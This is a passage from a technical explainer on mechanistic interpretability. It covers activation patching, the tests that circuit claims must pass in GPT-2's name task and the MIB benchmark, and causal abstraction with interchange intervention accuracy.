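the average effect of a small change in the state at position $t$ on the final state at the same or a later position $t'$, over a thousand prompts. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens. This comes closer to a causal quantity, but the average describes what such a state tends to lead to across many texts and not what the later layers do with it on the prompt at hand. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats its readouts as descriptions and not as evidence of causal use.

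Interventions can support a lens reading. Gupta and colleagues copied states from a run on a film-review question, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", into a run on a multiple-choice question with options A to D. When they copied an early-layer state, the model still answered with one of the four letters, but when they copied a late-layer state, it answered "positive" or "negative". The answers switched at about the layer where the tuned lens started to rank the valid options highest. Similarly, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that in Llama 3.1 70B the logit lens starts to converge on the final prediction around the middle of the network, which is also about where skipping a layer stops having much effect on what the model computes for later tokens.

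### Copying every position of a layer

Copying a whole layer always reproduces the full change in the output, and Tanyel and Ayvaz base their proof of this on the idea of a cut. For a given pair of inputs, a cut is a site whose states determine the output, together with things that are the same in both runs, such as the weights, the position indices and the attention mask. A complete cut is either of the following:

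- every position of one layer, in a network whose layers read only the layer before, for two inputs of the same length whose positions line up;
- the last layer's output at the last position, from which the network reads its prediction.

A partial cut is part of a layer, such as a single position, that is not a cut by itself because the output also depends on the other positions.

At a complete cut $C$, the recovery score is always 1. Write $h_C$ for the states at $C$ and $s$ for everything that the two runs share. By the definition of a cut, the metric is some function $z = F(h_C, s)$. The patched run has the source run's states at $C$ and the same $s$, so

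$$z_{\text{patched}} = F(h_C^{\text{source}}, s) = z_{\text{source}}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad R = \frac{z_{\text{source}} - z_{\text{base}}}{z_{\text{source}} - z_{\text{base}}} = 1.$$

The proof holds for any $F$, so the score would be 1 even in a network with random weights, as long as the two inputs give different outputs. A perfect score for a whole layer is a useful check that the patching code works, but it is not evidence about what the network computed.

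### Where information passes and where it comes from

A partial cut can give any score. In the mango example, the two inputs differ in one name, so copying the token vector at that position before layer 1 is the same as swapping the input and gives $R=1$. The last token, "to", is the same in both inputs, so copying its vector before layer 1 gives $R=0$, while copying its state after the last layer gives $R=1$. Every network that responds to the change must show this pattern at the two ends. In the layers between, patching single positions can show which positions carry the difference and at which layers it moves from one position to another.

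Tanyel and Ayvaz trace such a move in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the small language model they ran on their film review. The verb's share of the total effect fell from about half at layer 2 to 9% at layer 10, because the sentiment information was moving to the last word. The shares can also exceed 100%. In Pythia-410M, copying the states at the adjective and the verb together at layers 14 and 15 recovered about 120% of the total effect, so a run that mixes states from two inputs can give an output outside the range between the two original outputs.

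A high score at a position still doesn't mean that the network worked anything out there. In the mango sentence, the state of the repeated name may transmit a computed fact (that this name has occurred before) or only the name itself, which has been there since the first layer. Copying the whole state transfers both. The same limit applies to *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), which studies reasoning written out by language models. Copying in a full state made the model mention a chosen alternative as its next answer in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the copied state came from a random position in the same text. The paper does not claim to have isolated a decision variable, because a full state contains much besides the decision.

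Locating a computation takes an experiment that rules out the alternatives. To work out $A+B+C$, a model might add $A$ and $B$ at the position of $B$ and send the partial sum onwards, or it might send each number separately and do all the adding at the last token. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) prevented the partial sum. Up to a chosen layer, the experiment replaced the state at each position with its average over prompts that have the same token there. The average keeps what the token itself contributes and removes everything that depends on the other numbers. With this done through nearly half its layers, and only two later layers in which the last token could read the other positions, Llama-3-8B still got 99.5% of the sums that the intact model gets right. For multiplication in Llama-3.1-8B, the same restriction left only 50.3%. Llama-3-8B can therefore add three numbers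 without a partial sum at an earlier position, but the experiment does not rule out that the unaltered model forms one.

Comparing the states just before and just after one component can further narrow down where a computation happens. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month is six months after August. For each variable, they trained a small subspace of the last token's state and copied only that subspace between prompts. Just before the MLP block of layer 18, copying the subspace for the starting month worked on nearly every pair of prompts. Just after the block, its success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, and copying the subspace for the answer now worked on every pair. The MLP block evidently combines the starting month with the number of months to add. Results of this kind need a separate check, because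 copying a trained subspace can change the output more than copying the whole state does.

The model answers questions about months by first adding in ordinary numbers and then converting the sum to a month. Its states for months lie on a circle, which could suggest that it adds by moving around the circle. But probes found the circle at the last token only from about layer 22, after the model had already combined the numbers. Copying the relevant part of the state at layer 18 from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as often as it answers such questions correctly. Copying in the opposite direction, from a question about August into an addition prompt, made the model output 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases.

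### Two networks with the same states

Feucht and colleagues then studied the neurons in that MLP block, because the states alone don't determine which operation it performs. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, a forum post that traces how features in one layer's state affect those in the next, similarly argues that the residual stream gives the "what" and the "where", but that finding the "how" requires examining the layer that wrote the feature. Two invented networks, P and Q, show how much the states can leave undetermined.

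Networks P and Q both take an input $x$, which is 0 or 1, and keep a state $(x, a, y)$ that starts as $(x, 0, 0)$. In both, layer 1 writes $a = x$. Layer 2 writes $y = a$ in P and $y = x$ in Q. The output is $y$ after layer 2.

On input 0, every state in both networks is $(0,0,0)$. On input 1, the states in both go from $(1,0,0)$ to $(1,1,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$. The states agree at every layer on every input, so any probe, or any lens that only reads states, gives the same result on P as on Q. Both networks also produce the same outputs. But the entry $a$ produces the output in P and has no effect on it in Q.

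Copying a single entry of the state after layer 1 separates them, but copying the whole state does not, because the whole state is a complete cut. In the table, the base run has $x=0$, the source run has $x=1$, and the metric is $y$.

| Copied after layer 1 | State that layer 2 receives | $R$ in P | $R$ in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole state | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| only $a$ | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| only $x$ | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

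The copy that distinguishes P from Q creates the state $(0,1,0)$, which neither network normally produces at any layer on any input. The patches in the base-digit study also create combinations that don't arise normally, because the output positions there read the $D$ position as computed for one $N$ and the digits of another $N$ directly. P and Q differ only in what layer 2 would do with states that never arise when the networks run normally, and researchers disagree about whether a claim about a circuit has to cover that difference.

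## Circuits and the tests they must pass

The hypothetical networks P and Q go through the same states, but layer 2 uses layer 1's output only in P. A circuit claim is about connections of this kind, and holds that certain components and edges of a network produce a behaviour. The usual test is to run the network using only those components and edges.

### A subgraph and a replacement rule

A list of edges is not enough to run that test. As Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, point out, a component that loses an incoming edge still needs some value to read in its place. The input to component $v$ in the test run is

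$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{(u\to v)\,\in\, C} r_u \;+ \sum_{(u\to v)\,\notin\, C} \tilde r_u,$$

where $r_u$ is what component $u$ writes in the test run and $\tilde r_u$ is the replacement. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from a source run. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, use a rule of this form for image classifiers. Their source input is the same picture with the object cut out and the gap painted in.

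The choice of replacement value determines which edges belong to the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled rather than trained, so its algorithm is known exactly. At each position, the network outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". One of its attention heads reads the input directly but uses only the position of each token from that edge. Replacing the edge's value with one from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input, so the edge is left out of the circuit. Replacing it with zero removes the positions and breaks the output, so the edge is included. Earlier researchers had tested three search algorithms against the zero-replacement circuit, even though the algorithms used replacement values from other inputs,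 and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead compared them with the circuit defined by values from other inputs, all three recovered it perfectly.

Both answer keys are correct, because the two rules define different tasks. For the name task, replacing activations with zeros tests for everything the network needs, including whatever makes it produce a name at all. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves that information and tests only for what picks one name over the other. A circuit claim therefore has to specify the edges, the replacement rule, the inputs and the metric. Żukowska and colleagues include most of these in their definition of a circuit for a class of images, which consists of a dataset, a metric and a set of edges. Miller and colleagues list six choices in an ablation, such as whether to replace whole components or single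 edges, and find that seven well-known studies each made a different combination of choices.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* proposed three criteria for a circuit and applied them to the name task. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference between the right and wrong name when only the parts in $C$ run normally. Let $M$ be the whole network, and $A\setminus B$ the parts of $A$ that are not in $B$.

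A circuit $C$ is faithful if $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small, but a faithful circuit can omit parts that the network uses. Suppose two separate groups of parts, $C_1$ and $C_2$, can each do the task alone, and the network succeeds if either one does. Then $C_1$ is faithful by itself, although the network also uses $C_2$.

Completeness rules this out by requiring the circuit and the network to respond alike to damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

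$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. If the proposed circuit is $C_1$ and $K$ is all of $C_1$, the circuit has nothing left and fails, but the network still succeeds through $C_2$. The difference is large, so $C_1$ is not complete.

Minimality requires every part to matter. For each part $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other parts for which

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

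is large. The set $K$ is needed because of redundancy. In the circuit made of $C_1$ and $C_2$ together, removing one part of $C_1$ has no effect until $C_2$ is gone too.

The completeness criterion must hold for every subset of a circuit, and a circuit of 26 parts has about 67 million subsets. Researchers can only test a sample of them, so they can prove that a circuit fails the criterion but not that it passes.

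### The circuit for the name task

In the name task, GPT-2 small must complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, here "Juana". Across 100,000 examples, it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names. *Interpretability in the Wild* proposed a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads for this task, in seven groups.

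| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "Kristi", that "Kristi" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Look back from the second "Kristi" to the first and write down its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce a similar signal, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the last token and turn the name movers away from "Kristi" |
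| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Juana" from the last token and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The researchers replaced the output of every head outside the 26-head circuit with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, and left all the MLP blocks running. Most MLP blocks could be removed individually with little harm, but the model could not do the task when all the blocks after the first layer were removed. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only with the MLP blocks in place, and the study doesn't explain what those blocks contribute.

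The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the network's, so it kept 87% of the performance. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the score by only about 1% of the original logit difference. The circuit passed the completeness test when the researchers removed random subsets or whole groups of heads, but a search for bad cases found subsets whose removal left a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the network, nearly as large as the network's original logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was more faithful, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the network's, but removing random subsets or whole groups easily showed that it was incomplete.

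### Why a weak ablation result is ambiguous

The researchers found the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had contributed little before now copied the name to the output. The negative heads also pushed less strongly against the right answer, and one of them began to support it. The researchers suspected that training with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, had made GPT-2 able to work with parts missing, but they did not test this.

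Suppose head A contributes 2.0 of a 3.5 logit difference, and head B contributes nothing while A is present but 1.8 once A is removed. Removing A lowers the logit difference by 0.2. Removing a minor head that contributes 0.2 and has no backup lowers it by the same amount, so the size of the drop doesn't distinguish the main contributor from a minor one.

Two further experiments can tell them apart. Path patching keeps the other heads at their normal values, so B can't compensate and the loss of A's direct contribution causes a drop of 2.0. Removing A and B together also causes a drop of 2.0, but the researcher must already suspect B to know to run this test.

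Compensation also makes it less clear what a circuit should contain. The backup heads do little in the intact network, so a description of how GPT-2 normally does the task could reasonably leave them out. The completeness criterion still requires them, because it partly concerns how the network behaves when damaged.

### How the score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues retested the name-task circuit with small changes to the method. Replacing edges instead of whole heads raised its faithfulness substantially. Faithfulness fell when they used values from individual other sentences instead of averages, and when they replaced values at every token position instead of only outside the positions that the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores below 0%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well above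 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full network's did.

A circuit's score also depends on whether its logit difference is divided by the network's before or after averaging over sentences. Suppose the network's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. *Interpretability in the Wild* averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first. The scores also varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit matches the network on average but often not on a particular sentence.

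The original score of 87% is still correct, but it measures the circuit and the ablation together. I think the most useful response is to match the test to the claim, as Miller and colleagues recommend. If a circuit consists of edges at certain positions, the test should replace edges at the other positions.

### Testing circuits against chance

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi and colleagues therefore turned the ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests. In each test, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, and a candidate circuit passes unless the data give good reason to reject that hypothesis.

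- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the network are equally likely to outscore each other on a random input. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the network's, the null hypothesis is $|P(\Delta>0)-\tfrac12|<0.1$.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the score of what remains is statistically independent of the intact network's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge $e$ of the circuit changes its score more than removing a random extra edge $e'$ that someone has just added to it. The null hypothesis is $P(\delta(e)>\delta(e'))>0.9$, where $\delta$ is the average change in score.

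The tests covered six published circuits. Two belong to compiled networks. The other four continue a repeated sequence (induction), do the name task, complete a phrase such as "from the year 1289 to the year 12" with a later year, and predict the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Inputs on which the circuit outscores the network |
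|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass | none, scores are identical |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass | 3% |
| Name task | fail | fail | fail | 24% |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail | 7% |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | unclear | 10% |

The last minimality result is unclear. The paper's main table lists it as a pass, but its appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differed significantly from random ones. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weaker evidence than failing it, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often those tests miss a real flaw.

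The circuits did much better when compared with random subgraphs. Those for the name task and the later-year task were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the network. However, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the name-task circuit and about half from the later-year circuit with little loss of faithfulness, so the published circuits include edges that contribute little.

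### Whether circuits are stable and specific

Two studies from 2026 examine whether a circuit stays the same when researchers change how they extract it, and whether it is specific to one task.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logic proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared a normal network with one trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. For each, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the extracted circuit, and measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap was 0.666, but this came mostly from tie-breaking and was not good evidence of a shared circuit. Many heads had tied scores, and the software ranked tied heads by their number, which favours the same heads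 in both networks. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028. Overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline.

Two separately trained networks may use different circuits, so low overlap between them need not mean the method failed. But extracting a circuit twice from the same network gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80 between groups of connections, only slightly above the 0.75 to 0.77 for random sets of the same size. Other findings were stronger. Sheng and Fu removed the parts that appeared only in circuits for proofs that combine several rules. In the sparse network, accuracy on those proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the matching single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or more.

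In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition, the name task and school science questions, in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated effects. A task's circuit was the set of components selected for at least half of its examples. They then set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on its own task and on the other five. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from removing its own circuit, minus the average drop in its accuracy from removing the other tasks' circuits.

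| Unit | Share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks are consistent across examples but not specific to a task. Removing the circuit for science questions hurts addition about as much as removing the addition circuit does. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks, and zeroing those blocks is likely to hurt any task. Circuits of neurons are task-specific but share few neurons across examples. Replacing values with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

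The circuits also depended on the extraction method. Two ways of estimating effects gave circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23, while one of those methods gave circuits for different tasks with an overlap of 0.56. These circuits are sets of whole components at all positions, so the results may not apply to circuits made of particular edges at particular positions.

### The MIB benchmark

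Comparing extraction methods is difficult when every study chooses its own ablation and inputs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, fixed these choices for four tasks and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each base input comes with a set source input that supplies the replacement values. The benchmark defines faithfulness as a ratio,

$$f(C)=\frac{F(C)-F(\varnothing)}{F(M)-F(\varnothing)},$$

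where $F(\varnothing)$ is the score when every component takes its replacement value. A method has to supply circuits $C_k$ of many sizes, where $k$ is the share of the network's edges that the circuit may keep. Two areas summarise the results:

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is high when the circuits do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is near 0 when they behave like the network, including where parts of the network work against the right answer. On the name task in GPT-2 small, one leading method has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. These figures must come from different circuits, because an average $f$ of 1.85 would give a CMD of at least 0.85. The best circuit for performing the task therefore differs from the best circuit for explaining the network.

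Randomly chosen circuits have a CMD of about 0.7, and the best methods reach 0.01 to 0.03 on the name task. Measuring every edge by exact patching gave 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the higher value in Qwen may be due to the small number of examples they were able to use, or that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

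In a 2025 competition on the benchmark, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging the scores of several methods raised CPR on the name task in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. This method's CMD was 0.08 or lower in eight of the nine settings the team entered, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where a simpler method scored 0.09.

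The CMD integral weights all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with more than 10% of the edges make up 90% of its range. A method whose circuits fail completely below 1% of the edges and match the network perfectly above that would still have a CMD of about 0.01, so a low CMD is not evidence of a small circuit. *MIB* also includes a network trained to contain a known circuit, which tests whether a method ranks the true edges above the others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.81 and exact edge patching scored 0.28.

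### What a passing circuit leaves unsaid

A circuit that passes these tests is sufficient for a behaviour under one replacement rule and on one set of inputs. The results do not depend on what anyone believes the parts compute. Swapping the labels "name mover" and "duplicate-token head" in the table above would not change $F(C)$ or any score derived from it. The results of causal scrubbing, a stricter kind of test, do depend on such labels.

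The evidence for the labels in *Interpretability in the Wild* therefore came from other experiments. To check that name movers copy names, the researchers worked out what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. The name was among the head's top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also examined what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers, by patching in their outputs from sentences with altered names or word order. The logit difference was roughly

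$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the heads signal the original position of the repeated name and −1 if they signal the other name's position. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 if they signal the repeated name itself, −1 if they signal the other name, and 0 if they signal an unrelated one. The heads thus mostly transmit where the repeated name first occurred, and only secondarily which name it is. No faithfulness score could have revealed this.

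The researchers also tested sentences in which both names occur twice, a case the strike-out rule does not decide. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of these sentences, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. The repetition made errors more common, as the circuit suggests, but the model still preferred the right name about three-quarters of the time.

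## Causal abstraction: when a network implements an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a claim about what a circuit's parts compute is true. A circuit's faithfulness score can't support such a claim. The theory treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, with variables that an experimenter can overwrite. The network implements the algorithm if overwriting part of the network always has the same result as overwriting the matching variable in the algorithm.

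### The condition

The low-level model $L$ is the network, and the high-level model $H$ is the algorithm. Each is a structural causal model, a set of variables linked by functions. If $i$ is an intervention on the network, $L_i$ is the network with that change made, and $\mathrm{Run}(L_i)$ gives the resulting values of all its variables. Giving the network an input also counts as an intervention, because it sets the input variables.

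Two maps connect the models. The map $\tau$ turns a list of network values into values for the algorithm's variables, and the map $\omega$ turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The condition is

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}) \quad\text{for every allowed intervention } i.$$

An experimenter can change the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's variables, or translate the change first, make it in the algorithm and run that. For the network to implement the algorithm, both procedures must give the same value for every one of these variables, including the intermediate ones.

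Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) introduced this condition as "exact transformation" in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. Their example of a failure is total cholesterol, which doctors once treated as a cause of heart disease. Some trials found that raising it increased the risk, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and have opposite effects on the heart. No function from total cholesterol to risk can predict the effects of both diets, so a model with only that variable isn't a consistent description of the body.

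Rubenstein and colleagues also require $\omega$ to preserve order. If one intervention includes all the changes another makes, its translation must include all the changes in the other's translation. The two models then stay consistent when an experimenter makes one change and later adds a second.

### Stricter definitions

The allowed interventions affect how strict the condition is. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes 99 voters who may see two advertisements. The high-level model keeps only the vote totals of three groups and the winner. It is a good description if the experimenter can change only the advertisements. If the experimenter can also fix one person's vote, it's unclear what the corresponding change to the group totals would be. But allowing very few interventions makes the condition too easy to meet. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an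 example in which a high-level model still satisfies the condition after losing one of its causal relationships.

Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformation is too permissive for two further reasons. It compares probability distributions, so a convenient distribution over the inputs can hide differences between the models. It also lets the researcher choose $\omega$ separately from $\tau$, which can hide differences between the interventions. Their stricter definitions drop the probabilities and derive $\omega$ from $\tau$. "Strong abstraction" also requires every possible intervention on the algorithm to have a counterpart in the network.

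The strictest of their definitions, constructive abstraction, is the one most used for neural networks. The researcher sorts the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one group $\Pi_X$ for each variable $X$ of the algorithm and one for the variables that correspond to nothing in the algorithm. A map $\pi_X$ turns the values in $\Pi_X$ into a value of $X$. These maps determine $\tau$ and $\omega$, and $H$ is a constructive abstraction of $L$ if the condition holds for interventions on whole groups. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under a few technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes some that are not.

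*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied the constructive definition to trained networks. In *Causal Abstraction*, the fullest statement of the theory so far, Geiger and colleagues show that any abstraction of this kind amounts to three simplifications: dropping some variables, merging others into one, and then merging values that make no difference to the algorithm.

### A network that compares two pairs

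*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the definition with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. $B_1$ records whether the first pair matches, $B_2$ records whether the second does, and the answer is "same relation" if $B_1 = B_2$.

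Their network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. They set the weights by hand. Let each input be 0 or 1, and write $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for the larger of $z$ and 0. The first hidden layer computes

$$a_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad a_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad a_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad a_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3).$$

At most one unit in each pair is positive, so $a_1+a_2$ equals $p=|x_1-x_2|$ and $a_3+a_4$ equals $q=|x_3-x_4|$. The second hidden layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p)$, $p$ and $q$. The output adds the first two and subtracts 0.99 times the others:

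$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p-q|-0.99(p+q)\big).$$

An output of 0 means "same relation". If both pairs match, $y=0$. If both differ, the expression in brackets is −1.98, so $y$ is again 0. If only one pair differs, $y=0.01$. The minus sign is necessary because adding the last term would give 1.98 when both pairs differ, which is a wrong output.

We align the algorithm with the network by matching $B_1$ to the units $a_1$ and $a_2$, $B_2$ to $a_3$ and $a_4$, and the answer to $y$. We leave the second hidden layer unmatched. We use the base input $(1,1,1,0)$, where only the entries of the second pair differ, and the source input $(0,1,0,0)$, where only the entries of the first pair differ.

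| Copied from the source run | First hidden layer | $p, q$ | $y$ | Network's verdict | Algorithm's verdict with $B_1$ copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 1 | 0.01 | different | same |
| $a_1$ and $a_2$ | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1, 1 | 0 | same | same |
| only $a_1$ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 1 | 0.01 | different | same |

Copying both units has the predicted effect, but copying only $a_1$ has none, because $a_1$ is 0 in both runs. Copying only $a_2$ would work for this source but not for $(1,0,0,0)$, where the difference shows up in $a_1$. Neither unit encodes $B_1$ by itself, because each detects a difference in only one direction.

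The unaltered base and source runs both output "different", but the patched run outputs "same". A recovery score would be undefined here because it divides by the difference between the base and source outputs, which is zero. We can still use the algorithm to predict the result of the swap.

One pair of inputs doesn't establish the abstraction, but a network this small allows a complete check. *Causal Abstraction* has a larger version with three shapes instead of two values, which gives 81 inputs. A full check takes 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs when copying one variable, and 531,441 combinations when copying both variables from different sources. The network behaved as the algorithm predicts in every case.

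Even a complete check covers only values that actually occur. Suppose an experimenter sets $a_1$ and $a_2$ both to 1, which no input does. The rule "equal units mean a matching pair" then gives a match, but $p$ is 2 and the network treats the pair as different. Beckers and Halpern require each $\pi_X$ to cover all possible values of its group, which would rule out this alignment. Geiger and colleagues leave $\pi_X$ undefined for values that never occur, so they allow only interventions that copy values from other runs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that this may be the more natural choice for neural networks.

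The restriction applies to each group separately, so copying can still produce combinations of groups that never occur together. Such combinations let causal abstraction distinguish the invented networks P and Q, which go through identical states. If an algorithm computes $A$ from the input and the output from $A$, and $A$ is matched to the entry $a$, only P responds to a copy of $a$ as the algorithm predicts.

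The claim leaves out the second hidden layer, so it doesn't cover how the network compares $p$ with $q$. A network that instead computed $p+q-2pq$, which is 1 when exactly one pair differs and 0 otherwise, would implement the same algorithm.

### Changing the coordinates first

Trained networks rarely give a variable its own units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network that answers "true" when both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

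$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ,\qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ,$$

and it answers "true" if $h_1+h_2-1.8$ is positive. Its answers are always right. Now match the first input's variable in the algorithm to $h_1$, and copy it from the input $(1,1)$ into a run on $(0,1)$. The algorithm now has two true inputs and gives "true". The network has $h_1=0.60$ and $h_2=0.94$, which gives −0.26 and the answer "false".

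The network stores the two inputs separately, along tilted axes. Rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees gives coordinates equal to $x_1$ and $x_2$. If the experimenter copies the first coordinate and then rotates the vector forward by 20 degrees, the result is exactly the hidden vector the network computes for $(1,1)$, and the network answers "true".

The rotation is a simple alignment map, an invertible function that describes the same network in new variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system once it is re-described by such a map. The definition depends on which maps are permitted, and researchers disagree about how wide that class may be.

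Copying a rotated coordinate leaves each neuron's new value partly dependent on the base input, so it doesn't set any neuron to a constant. *Causal Abstraction* extends the theory to such operations, which Geiger and colleagues call interventionals. An interventional replaces a variable's function with a new one built from the old, such as one that computes a number as usual and then changes the tens digit to 7. To count as overwriting a variable, a family of interventionals must share two properties of ordinary overwriting. Changes to different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second change to the same variable must fully replace the first. Setting digits meets both requirements, but flipping a bit does not, because flipping it again restores the original value.

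### Interchange intervention accuracy

A network trained on a realistic task will almost never satisfy the condition exactly, so researchers need to measure how close it comes. Geiger and colleagues' measure of approximate abstraction depends on three choices: how to score the match between the two sides of the equation, how often to test each intervention, and how to summarise the scores. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the worst case as its summary.

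Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, scores 1 if the two final answers agree and 0 if they don't, and takes the average. For a variable $X$ and a set $D$ of base and source inputs,

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\,L_{X\leftarrow s}(b)=H_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\,\big].$$

Here $L_{X\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on the base input $b$ after the experimenter replaces the activation at the site matched to $X$ with its value from the source run, and $H_{X\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on $b$ after the same swap at $X$.

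The hand-built equality network has 16 inputs and therefore 256 pairs. Copying both $a_1$ and $a_2$ gives the predicted answer on all of them, an IIA of 100%. Copying only $a_1$ gives the predicted answer on 176 pairs, an IIA of 69%. Copying nothing gives an IIA of 50%, because the swap doesn't change the algorithm's answer in half of the pairs. An IIA is therefore hard to judge without knowing how often the swaps in $D$ should change the answer.

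IIA is also weaker evidence than the exact condition it substitutes for. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA uses only the algorithm's final output and ignores its variables, mechanisms and causal graph. The exact condition also compares intermediate values. According to *PLOT* (2026), a high IIA supports the proposed match on the pairs tested but doesn't by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction.

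### Distributed alignment search

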